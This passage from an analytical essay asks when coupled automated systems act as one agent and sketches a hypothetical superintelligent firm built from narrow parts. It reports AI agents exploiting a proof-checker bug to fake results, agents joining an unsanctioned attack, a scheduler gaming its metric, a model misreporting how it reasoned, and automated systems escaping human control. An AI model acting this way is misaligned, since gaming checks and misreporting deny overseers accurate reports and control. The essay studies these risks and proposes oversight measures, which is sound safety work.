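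0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.73.

| Plant | Critic's prediction if watered | Critic's prediction if not watered | Actor's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fern | 0.73 | 0.24 | Water |
| Cactus | 0.17 | 0.66 | Don't water |

The critic's score is −(reward − prediction)², so it depends only on accuracy. The critic would get a perfect score for correctly predicting that the plant will die. The actor's score is whatever the critic predicts, so the actor would score just as well with a critic that overestimated the reward as with a healthy plant. Neither part is trying to maximise the true reward. Yet the pair waters the fern and not the cactus, as a single chooser trying to make the plant grow would. The numbers are invented, but Jørgensen and colleagues prove that the match holds whatever the probabilities are.

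The result explains why the actor and critic together clearly have an incentive to affect the soil, even though a standard method for identifying an AI system's incentives suggests that neither has one alone. A safety check that examined the two parts separately could therefore miss the pair's incentive.

The proof assumes the critic's predictions are right for both actions, including one the system never takes. A real critic might give up on watering after a few unlucky trials, as Dou and colleagues' trading programs gave up on large orders. The translation also has no counterpart for the critic, so it doesn't cover tampering with the critic. If someone made the critic overrate watering, the pair would drown the cactus, but a chooser that wanted the plant to grow would not. So the pair counts as one agent when the plant or the soil changes, but not under every change an attacker could make.

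Parts with the same goal don't always form one agent, even if parts with different goals can. Suppose two programs each choose option A or option B. Both score 1 if they both choose A, 2 if they both choose B, and nothing if they differ. Once both have chosen A, neither gains by switching alone, so they can stay with A. A single agent choosing for both would always pick B, so treating the two programs as one agent predicts the wrong choice.

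The same two programs would pass if each correctly assumed, when choosing, that the other would adapt to it. Jørgensen and colleagues note that different ideas of rational choice may be especially relevant to AI agents that deal with copies of themselves or can inspect one another's internal settings. Ten thousand copies of one model might therefore act as one agent, whereas ten thousand rival programs with the same incentives would not.

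### Goals that explain nothing

We can describe almost anything as an agent if we are free to choose its goal. A stone's behavior fits the goal of lying still, and a market crash fits the goal of ruining shareholders.

Jørgensen and colleagues accept part of this objection. If a stone is assigned a goal that scores every outcome equally, anything it does is a best response, so describing it as an agent predicts nothing. They therefore define a non-trivial agent as one that would follow different rules in at least two situations, which excludes the stone because it has only one way of behaving.

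This is still a weak condition. A shop could adopt an arbitrary new rule for setting prices whenever its rival changes its pricing rule. The shop would satisfy the definition, because its rule varies with the situation and total indifference between outcomes fits every rule it might adopt. But that supposed goal explains nothing. A useful goal must also rule out some of the things the system could have done. The more exceptions we add to make a goal fit, the less reason we have to prefer it to a description of the parts.

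The definition of non-triviality leads to a limit on where agency can emerge. If every part of a would-be collective agent follows a rule that stays the same however the rest of the system changes, then under two conditions the whole is not a non-trivial agent either, however purposeful it looks. A part with a fixed rule can still react to events, as a thermostat does, but it can't switch to a different rule when the old one stops working.

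One condition is that every change in the simple model must correspond to some possible change in the parts. The other is that the simple model must distinguish all the inputs that the parts could distinguish. Suppose a thermostat heats a room below 18 degrees, and a simple model records any temperature below 20 as "cold". In a mild winter, when cold days reach 19, the model records "cold" and the heater stays off. In a hard winter, when the temperature falls below 18, the model still records "cold" but the heater comes on. The thermostat would appear to have changed its rule, but only because the model records both temperatures as the same input.

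This result is somewhat reassuring about systems of fixed-rule programs, but not about learning programs or language-model agents, which can change how they act when circumstances change. Jørgensen and colleagues call it a first example and want a fuller theory of when agency emerges. They suggest such results could eventually help with safety methods in which AI systems argue against each other, since these methods may fail if the opponents are in effect one agent. Drexler's plan to have one service criticise another's proposals could fail for the same reason.

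Their models also describe behaviour after it has settled. They don't naturally cover the learning process or strategies that keep cycling, so they would be a poor tool for studying a crash minute by minute.

### Countries as single choosers

Real groups rarely match a one-agent model exactly, so Jørgensen and colleagues also measured how close a group can come. They simulated five countries with 1,000 citizens in total. Each citizen benefits from their own country's pollution up to a point and suffers from the world's total. Each country votes on its level of pollution.

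The researchers then changed the citizens' preferences, as a tax or a campaign might, and tried to predict the new pollution levels by treating each country as a single decision-maker. They trained a neural network to learn how changes in citizens' preferences affect the country's preferences. For comparison, they calculated the error from predicting no change in pollution.

| Voting rule | How the country decides | Error, one-agent model | Error, predicting no change |
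|---|---|---|---|
| Vickrey-Clarke-Groves | Citizens report their preferences, payments make honesty worthwhile, and the level with the greatest total benefit wins | 0.062 | 1.254 |
| Median | The middle vote wins | 0.142 | 1.248 |
| Random dictator | One citizen, picked at random, decides | 5.077 | 4.645 |

The low error in the top row was expected, because a perfect translation provably exists for that rule. The median voting result is more informative, because there was no such guarantee and the one-agent model still cut the error by 89%. With a random dictator, where each dictator has a consistent goal but every draw brings a new dictator, the model did 9% worse than predicting no change.

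The citizens were the same in all three tests, so the results differed because of the procedure for combining their votes. Jørgensen and colleagues offer the simulation only as a proof of concept, and each country in it votes on just one number. When a group votes on several connected questions, its majority views can contradict each other, as in the puzzle about three agents advising on a takeover.

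### Why a group may need a view of its own

Pettit (2003), in *Groups with Minds of Their Own*, gives the example of a political party that decides its policies by majority vote. In March it votes on whether to raise taxes, in June on defence spending, and in September on other spending. Suppose that it can't borrow, so that raising both kinds of spending would require higher taxes. With three members, the votes might be:

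| Member | Raise taxes? | Raise defence spending? | Raise other spending? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | No | Yes | No, cut it |
| B | No | No, cut it | Yes |
| C | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Majority | No | Yes | Yes |

The majority's decisions don't form a workable budget, even though each member's votes do. The March and June decisions together imply that the party can't raise other spending, yet in September two of the three members vote to raise it.

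The party could let all three votes stand, but then nobody would take its programme seriously, and it couldn't carry the programme out. Otherwise it must overrule a majority, either by letting the first two decisions settle the third or by reversing one of them. Pettit argues that any group with a lasting purpose will meet this problem, because its past decisions will come to restrict later ones. If the group always reversed its earlier decisions, its commitments would be worthless, so it will often have to hold a view that most of its members reject.

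Sometimes a group reaches a conclusion that every member rejects. In another of his examples, three workers who own a company will give up a pay rise to buy safety equipment if the danger is serious, the equipment works and the loss is bearable. Each worker doubts a different point, so all three oppose the purchase. But two of the three accept each point, so if they vote point by point, the company will buy the equipment.

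List and Pettit (2002) prove in *Aggregating sets of judgments* that no systematic way of combining votes that meets some undemanding conditions can solve the problem in general. Their *Group agency and supervenience* (2006) argues that what a group thinks about one question depends on its members' views on many questions, so knowing every member's opinion on that question generally doesn't reveal the group's. A reply, *Group doxastic rationality need not supervene on individual rationality* (2006), doubts that even this dependence is necessary, and suggests that feedback between the group's reasoning and some of its members' behaviour is probably enough to explain group agency.

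Drexler used a similar voting puzzle to show that a set of services need not act as one agent. Pettit adds that a group with work to do has a reason to fix inconsistencies in its decisions, and that fixing them makes it more like an agent. Software developers have the same reason, because a system that orders steel for a bridge it has decided not to build wastes money. Somebody will probably add a component that checks new decisions against old ones. An engineer who was only trying to make a set of services reliable could therefore bring it closer to being a single agent.

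Philosophers disagree about whether behaving like an agent is all there is to being one. Daniel Dennett counts a thing as an agent if we can usefully predict its behaviour by treating it as having beliefs and goals. List (2021), in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, treats such predictive success only as good evidence of agency. For him, an agent must represent how things are and how it would like them to be, and be able to act on both. Firms and states can qualify, but pedestrians on a street and workers on strike do not. He describes group agents as a kind of AI that runs on social "hardware". *Five elements of group agency* (2023) also requires members to accept the guidance of a spokesperson or other common voice, which lets the group make and honour commitments.

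The choice of standard matters most when something goes wrong. List discusses a ferry that sank in the English Channel in 1987, killing almost 200 people. An inquiry found sloppiness throughout the ferry company, but the law held no individual responsible to a degree that seemed to fit the harm. Treating the company as an agent would have let a court hold it responsible as well. The predictive test is more useful for forecasting what a system will do next, because it also applies to systems that a court could not sensibly hold responsible.

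### The test applied to three cases

Jørgensen and colleagues don't apply their test to control planes, pricing programs or groups of language-model agents. The verdicts below are based on informal reasoning from what researchers have reported about each, and a proper causal model could show that they are wrong.

**A cloud control plane is probably not one agent.** The goal "keep 50 copies running" predicts how Borg responds to lost copies, but a control plane stops looking like one agent when the effects of its actions change. If every extra copy began to slow down a shared database, an agent that wanted a working service would stop adding copies, but a Kubernetes controller would keep adding them until it reached its target. Its parts follow fixed rules, so the limiting result probably applies. The answer changes if we count the engineers as parts. During the AWS outage, they worked out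 what was wrong and changed their methods, which the automation couldn't do.

**A pair of pricing programs is a rough and fragile agent.** Treating the two as one company predicts that prices will recover after a forced cut, but not how the programs divide sales when one seller has lower costs. It also gets the path of the recovery wrong, because a single owner would restore the old price at once instead of cutting further for a round. Assuming that the imaginary owner wants to treat both sellers fairly would improve the fit, but adding exceptions like this makes a goal less informative. The coordination also mostly disappears when a program gets a new partner. By the stricter standards, the pair doesn't qualify as an agent, because it has no common voice and neither program's table represents a joint goal.

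**A group of language-model agents may or may not count as one agent.** Suppose an orchestrator must produce a financial report. If a website is down, it can send a worker to another source, and if the user wants a different company covered, it can change the whole plan. We can predict these changes better from the single goal of producing the report than from a list of the agents, so the group probably counts as one agent while the task lasts. Much of the agency may belong to the orchestrator, with the workers serving as its tools. Similar models that aren't organised may have no significant common goal, like the agents on MoltBook that ignored almost every exam question.

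The 700 or so OpenAI agents that joined an unsanctioned attack are harder to classify. Their behaviour was coordinated, but it could have come from one shared aim or from many agents copying their neighbours. A record of what they did once can't show which. Investigators would need to rerun the situation in a sealed copy, remove whatever the attack was supposed to gain, and see whether the agents abandoned the attack together.

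## A superintelligence made of coupled automation: its parts, its limits and its effect on forecasts

No existing system is both broad and made entirely of narrow parts, so anyone asking whether one could be superintelligent has to work from a hypothetical design. The one used here is a firm that ships goods, trades commodities and runs its own data centres. It has no language models. People own it, but its staff make none of the day-to-day decisions.

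### The parts

Most of the parts resemble something that already works:

| Part | What it does in the firm | Nearest working example |
|---|---|---|
| Predictors | Each estimates one thing, such as next week's coffee sales in Hamburg | The networks that predicted energy use in Google's data centres |
| Optimisers | Each uses predictions to choose one kind of plan, such as a ship's route | Borg's scheduler |
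| Actuators | Place orders, move cranes, start programs | A trading firm's execution algorithm |
| Allocation | Divides money, computing power and ship space among the other parts | A market's order book |
| Control plane | Tests new versions of parts, deploys them and retires the ones that do badly | Kubernetes, which starts and replaces programs but doesn't judge their work |
| Commissioning process | Builds a new part when a task has none | AlphaEvolve, although a person has to supply the problem and the scoring test |

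The system could allocate resources through internal prices or a central planner. Suppose two optimisers, a routing program and a warehouse program, need the same 100 hours of computing tonight. The routing program estimates that each hour will save $40, and the warehouse program estimates $25. If they bid from fixed budgets, the price rises above $25 and the routing program gets the hours. A planner could get the same result by collecting and ranking the estimates.

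The choice matters more when something goes wrong. *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems* (Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues, 2026) applies the theory of computer networks to teams of language-model agents. When a central program hands out the work, one slow member can hold up everyone. Members that choose their own work avoid that wait but send more messages and sometimes overwrite one another's results. The firm would probably use both methods, with prices to allocate computing power and a planner to assign ships, since two programs can't send one ship to different ports.

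### One day in the firm

At 2:10 a.m., a weather predictor raises the chance that a storm will close Hamburg's port from 20% to 70%. A routing optimiser recalculates the cheapest route for every ship nearby and diverts two carrying coffee to Antwerp, so their cargo will reach German roasters three days late. A trading program that tracks expected stocks in each city buys coffee already stored in Hamburg. These calculations double the internal price of computing, so the data centres' scheduler postpones a training run until noon, when electricity is cheaper.

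At nine, customs officials in Antwerp start rejecting the firm's declarations with an unfamiliar error code. A new rule requires proof of where each sack of coffee grew, and the firm has no part that handles this. The commissioning process gathers accepted and rejected declarations and trains several programs to predict which documents customs will accept. It then submits test declarations and uses the replies to improve the programs. By seven in the evening, the control plane is sending 1% of shipments through the best program, and it raises that share as rejections fall.

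Shortly before midnight, the control plane retires the program that predicts coffee sales in Hamburg. The program's errors have grown since a competitor opened there, and a version trained on recent sales is more accurate.

The firm has nobody who could be interviewed about these events. A roaster who asked why the coffee went to Antwerp could get the estimated cost of each route, but no account of a decision to prepare for a storm. The trading program had no weather data, and the weather predictor had no coffee data. The firm's programs run in several data centres, and if one closes, the scheduler moves the work elsewhere. The firm's goals are numbers in a file, such as cost per tonne delivered, late deliveries per thousand, and trading profit after an allowance for risk.

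The writer Brian Tomasik expects AI to look more like coupled automation than like a robot. In *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Future Suffering*, he calls AI "more of a network property than a localized, discrete actor". He borrows an analogy from the economist Robin Hanson, in which someone in the year 1000 hears that "industry" is coming and that it involves iron and coal. That person might have pictured a single object that a blacksmith would forge and wave about in the town square.

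### Why commissioning matters most

Without its process for commissioning new parts, the firm would only be a broad collection of narrow systems. Extra parts would make it broader, but each would do a job that somebody had anticipated. Suppose the firm starts with a part for every task it receives, and each year 2% of its tasks are replaced by new ones that no part can do. After ten years, it can do about 82% of its work (0.98¹⁰). If it can reliably commission new parts, it can keep up with these changes and enter industries its designers never considered. Drexler includes "the service of developing new services" in his proposal for much the same reason.

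So commissioning would turn a broad collection into general intelligence, and it is the part nobody has fully automated. The customs problem was easy because customs scored every attempt. If a client asked the firm to run a hospital, something would have to work out which parts a hospital needs, how to fit them together and what counts as doing each job well.

Evolution shows that this doesn't require a general mind. It produced eyes, immune systems and human brains by varying what already existed and keeping what survived, without understanding what it was producing. A commissioning process could likewise try huge numbers of designs and keep the ones that worked.

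This might take enormous resources, though. Tomasik points out that evolution needed the equivalent of immense computing power over millions of years to fine-tune the brain. Evolution also didn't need anyone to write a test of success, because organisms that failed left no descendants. The firm has a similar test only where failures happen quickly, do little harm and are easy to see, so nobody should run a hospital this way.

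Adding more automated researchers might help less than one would hope. *AIRA_2* (2026) describes AI agents that do research, and models their performance as rising with

log(*γt* + 1) × log(*βN* + 1),

where *t* is time, *N* is the number of subagents, and *γ* and *β* are constants fitted to the results. If *β* were 1, going from one subagent to 100 would multiply this by less than seven. The researchers chose a formula with diminishing returns in advance, so it is a convenient summary of their results and doesn't prove that returns must diminish.

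### Brains as collections of simpler algorithms

Tomasik once dismissed AI programs as "just a bunch of hacks". He changed his mind after studying cognitive science and seeing that the brain's own algorithms can look just as dumb up close. He concluded that brains and narrow AI differ in degree and not in kind, and that broad AI could plausibly come from combining narrow programs in the right way.

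Some of the brain's anatomy supports his view. The brain has specialised structures, such as the basal ganglia for learning from rewards and the amygdala for processing fear, and it has no obvious small region that does the general thinking.

But some parts of the brain are much less narrow than a program like Stockfish. In blind people, the area that normally handles vision can process sound instead. Tomasik discusses this evidence, which has led some researchers to suspect that the cortex runs one general learning algorithm. He replies that even if it does, the algorithm may explain only how the brain sorts inputs, not everything it does. The firm's commissioning process is similarly flexible because it can apply the same training method to coffee sales or customs forms, but the trained programs stay narrow. A firm that can commission parts is therefore more like a brain than one that can't.

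Evolution also shaped the brain's parts together with the connections between them, whereas the firm's parts come from separate projects. Tomasik himself thinks the hard part of building AGI is connecting narrow modules into a system that can work out which ability to use when, so an exception for "stitching" is a large one.

The comparison with the brain is also limited evidence for coupled automation, because almost anything looks unintelligent at a small enough scale. A large language model, for example, consists of simple arithmetic repeated an enormous number of times. The brain is good evidence that unintelligent parts can make up an intelligent whole, but it gives no reason to expect separate programs joined by prices and records to do so sooner than a single large network.

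### Steps that have to wait

The firm can't react arbitrarily fast just by adding parts, because some steps need the result of an earlier one. Amdahl's law limits the firm just as it limits an organisation of people. If a fraction *p* of a job can be divided among *N* workers and the rest can't be divided at all, the job gets faster by a factor of

1 ÷ ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*N*).

Suppose the customs program would have taken 50 hours to build on one machine, with 40 hours of training that the firm can divide among machines and 10 hours of waiting for customs to answer one test after another. Then *p* is 40/50, or 0.8.

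| Machines | Hours of training | Hours of waiting | Total hours | Times as fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 10 | 50 | 1 |
| 4 | 10 | 10 | 20 | 2.5 |
| 16 | 2.5 | 10 | 12.5 | 4 |
| 1,000 | 0.04 | 10 | 10.04 | 4.98 |

A million machines still couldn't make the job more than five times as fast.

Mieczkowski and colleagues tested the law on teams of up to five language-model agents with 20 programming subtasks. Teams gained most when 18 of the subtasks were independent, and hardly at all when 16 depended on one another. Even on the mostly independent work, the teams fell significantly short of the law's limit, which for five agents is about 3.6 times the speed of one. The shortfall came mainly from two of the three models.

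*Model-Native Computing Architecture* (2026) attributes such shortfalls partly to coordination in ordinary language, which is less precise than the fixed formats programs normally use. The firm's narrow parts exchange numbers, so they might lose less. Adding more parts would still bring diminishing returns. If 90% of a job can be divided among workers, the tenth worker increases the overall speed by 0.26 times that of a single worker, and the hundredth by only 0.008 times. At some point it becomes better to reorganise the job so that more of it can be divided than to add workers.

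Reorganising won't always work. According to *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (2025), some problems are inherently serial, including many that involve predicting physical systems or making a sequence of decisions.

Amdahl's law is a weaker objection to superintelligence than it may seem. A superintelligence has to outperform a large group of human experts, and 20,000 experts would also have to wait for goods to clear customs. The law also applies to a job of fixed size. A firm with 1,000 unrelated jobs could do them all at once, so the law limits how quickly the firm can respond to one problem much more than how many kinds of work it can do.

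### Metrics that stop tracking what matters

The firm measures late deliveries per thousand because its owners want satisfied customers. A new scheduling program could lower that figure by refusing difficult orders. The control plane would compare the old and new versions, find fewer late deliveries, and deploy the program everywhere.

Genewein and colleagues describe a similar case, an experiment by Paglieri and colleagues (2026). A group of AI agents had to prove increasingly hard mathematical conjectures at a simulated conference, where an automatic checker judged the proofs. One agent found a bug that let it rewrite a problem as a trivial one, and the trick spread quickly through the group. Some agents then pointed out the cheating, tried to alert the organisers, and eventually staged a boycott.

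Genewein and colleagues doubt that such cases are isolated accidents. Designers build automatic checks around the behaviour they anticipate, and a system strongly optimised to score well will tend to find behaviour they did not anticipate. The problem is worse for the coupled firm than for a group of language-model agents, because a narrow part, such as a scheduling program, has no standard other than its score and so could not have objected to the behaviour.

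More metrics would help, such as counts of refused orders and lost customers, and a drop in payments would eventually reveal a serious problem. But customers can only respond to problems they notice, and people who aren't customers, such as those living near a port, may not affect any of the numbers.

### Slow feedback and unfamiliar problems

A trading program may get thousands of results a day, but a program that designs coffee packaging has to wait until a ship arrives to learn how much coffee got damp. If a voyage takes three weeks, five redesigns that each build on the last need at least 15 weeks, even if the program tests many designs on different ships at once. Kelly's point about experiments applies here, and Genewein and colleagues also note that chemical reactions and heavy machinery don't speed up when computers do.

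These delays may affect coupled automation more than other forms of superintelligence. A process that only keeps whichever designs score well probably needs more test voyages than a mind that understood why coffee gets damp, because such a mind could rule out most designs without testing them.

The firm would also struggle to recognise a new kind of cause. Genewein and colleagues suggest imagining a language model trained on as much text as today's models, but with only pre-Newtonian science in that text. They think it very unlikely that this model could reason its way to general relativity. The firm's narrow parts start with even less, because each works only with the inputs somebody has given it. If a mould that no sensor detects is ruining the coffee, the firm can keep retraining its damage predictor without ever discovering the mould.

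Errors also build up over long tasks. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (Liang, 2026) calculates how often a person must check an automated system. If each step succeeds 99% of the time, the person must check every 22 steps to keep the chance of success between checks at 80%. At 99.9% per step, they can wait 223 steps. More reliable parts reduce the number of checks by a constant factor, but a task twice as long still needs about twice as many.

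Liang extends this to unfamiliar decisions, which he treats like the indivisible part of a job in Amdahl's law. If a fixed share of decisions needs human judgement, human work grows in proportion to the task however good the AI becomes. He deliberately keeps the model simple, and says its assumption most likely to fail is that the system doesn't learn during a task. A commissioning process is a way of learning during a task, so if it worked well, Liang's conclusion might not apply to the firm. His model is therefore mainly a reason to doubt versions of the firm in which commissioning works badly.

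### General models that do the narrow parts' work

Coupled automation may also be unnecessary for superintelligence. Tomasik accepts that a general tool can sometimes make many specialised ones obsolete. In 2015, for example, DeepMind had a single program that could learn dozens of Atari video games without a special design for each. But he adds that the program played *Ms. Pac-Man* worse than people do and scored nothing on *Montezuma's Revenge*. He also says that Microsoft researchers later beat *Ms. Pac-Man* by concentrating on that one game.

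Language models have since taken over a lot of office work in the same way, and cost helps explain where narrow programs are still used. Suppose a general model costs 1 cent per decision, while a narrow program costs $45,000 to build and 0.1 cents per decision. The narrow program pays for itself after five million decisions. A scheduler that places 10,000 tasks a minute would reach that number in under nine hours, but an office that reviews 50 contracts a day would need over 270 years.

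Genewein and colleagues estimate that the computing cost of a fixed AI workload falls at least fourfold each year. If both running costs in this example fell fourfold a year for three years, the saving per decision would shrink by a factor of 64, and the narrow program would need 320 million decisions to pay for itself. AI would probably also make narrow programs cheaper to build, which would reduce the number of decisions needed. Tomašev and colleagues expect that specialised models may keep a slight price advantage even if the leading models become much cheaper.

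This seems to be the most serious obstacle to a superintelligence made only of narrow parts. Narrow programs should last in work that involves huge numbers of similar decisions or for which a general model is too slow. That describes trading and running data centres, but not most of the work a system must do to count as general.

### Language models in the control plane

A hybrid could avoid several of these problems. Language models would commission new programs and handle unusual events, and narrow programs would do the fast, repetitive work. In the firm, a language model could have read the customs rule before it took effect, written a description of the program needed, and asked an official about anything unclear. The finished program would then run without the language model, as Borg's scheduler runs the rule that AlphaEvolve found.

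The language model wouldn't need to be superintelligent itself. Tomasik quotes the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge, who thought the agent at the top of a superintelligence "might not appear to be much deeper than a human", although the organisation it coordinated would be far more capable. A model about as able as a good engineering manager could commission thousands of programs that each do one job better than any person.

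In the hybrid, a model that writes both a program and its test may make the same mistake in both, so the test should come from somewhere else when possible, as it did with customs. The model would also be too slow to intervene in a loop that takes a fraction of a second. It could now speak for the firm, but it might be wrong about how the firm works. Asked about the coffee, it might say that "we" saw a shortage coming, much as Claude 3.5 Haiku described carrying the 1 when it had added the numbers another way.

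Adding a language model also weakens the case for coupled automation as a route to superintelligence, because much of the system's generality then comes from the language model. One could test how much by simulating the firm without each half. Without the language model, the firm could keep shipping and trading until it met something new. Without the narrow programs, the language model would have to make every routing and trading decision itself, and would probably be too slow and expensive to compete. If both halves matter, neither "one mind" nor "a collection of programs" describes the firm well.

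I think this hybrid is more likely than the pure version, because companies can build it gradually from things they already use.

### What forecasters should measure

If superintelligence took this form, it might not arrive on a particular date. Tomašev and colleagues describe AGI that emerges from many agents as a "state of affairs" rather than an entity. The firm would take over one kind of work after another, and people could disagree for years about whether it was superintelligent yet. Forecasters could instead track the typical time between a new kind of task appearing and the firm having a part that does it better than experts, without human help, and predict when that time will fall below a week in, say, 20 industries.

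A firm could improve this figure by turning away hard tasks, so someone else would have to choose the tasks. National productivity figures wouldn't be a reliable substitute, because they could look disappointing just as the system was becoming capable. Tomašev and colleagues point out that electricity and computers seem to have lowered measured productivity at first, while firms paid to reorganise, and raised it later.

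Tests of single models would understate what the system can do. A language model that scored 60% on planning shipments might run a firm that scored 95%, because it could commission a routing program. Evaluators could give the same tasks to the whole system and to its best component, and report the difference. They would need access to the firm, and because the firm changes every day, another team might not be able to repeat the result. The difference could also come mostly from extra computing power or better tools rather than from how the parts work together. Some tasks, such as causing a shortage, are too dangerous to try on a firm connected to real markets.

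Forecasters who worry about dangerous AI often look for signs of bad motives in a model's statements. The pure version of the firm produces no statements, and in the hybrid, the language model's statements are a reliable guide to only one part. They would still be worth studying because that part commissions the others, but three other signs would cover more of the system.

**Human override.** The firm could record how often people reverse automated decisions and how long each reversal takes to have an effect. If the share of decisions reversed falls from 5% to 0.1%, the system may have improved, or people may have stopped checking. To help tell which, the firm could plant 100 deliberate mistakes and count how many the staff catch, although staff who expect a test may be unusually careful.

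A company can measure its dependence on automation by how long it could keep operating without it, ideally by switching it off to find out. If a port could work by hand for two weeks last year but only two days this year, its owners have less freedom to shut the system down. But companies tend to hold drills on quiet days, and a drill at one company doesn't show much about what would happen if all its suppliers stopped too. Dependence also indicates only how bad a failure would be and not how likely it is, since people depend completely on many things that are fairly safe, such as water pipes.

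**Loop speed.** The speed of a feedback loop matters relative to the time a person needs to notice a problem and stop it. If a loop takes two seconds and a person needs ten minutes, the loop runs 300 times before anyone can act, and an error that grows by 1% each time becomes about 20 times as large. Fast loops can still be safe if they shrink errors, as a good thermostat does, or if an automatic safeguard is equally fast. In Tomasik's example, the 2010 crash, an automatic pause halted the fall in futures before people could have understood it. Critch's automated companies show that slow loops can also be dangerous. They take years to escape human control, so a monitor that looked only for fast loops would probably miss them.
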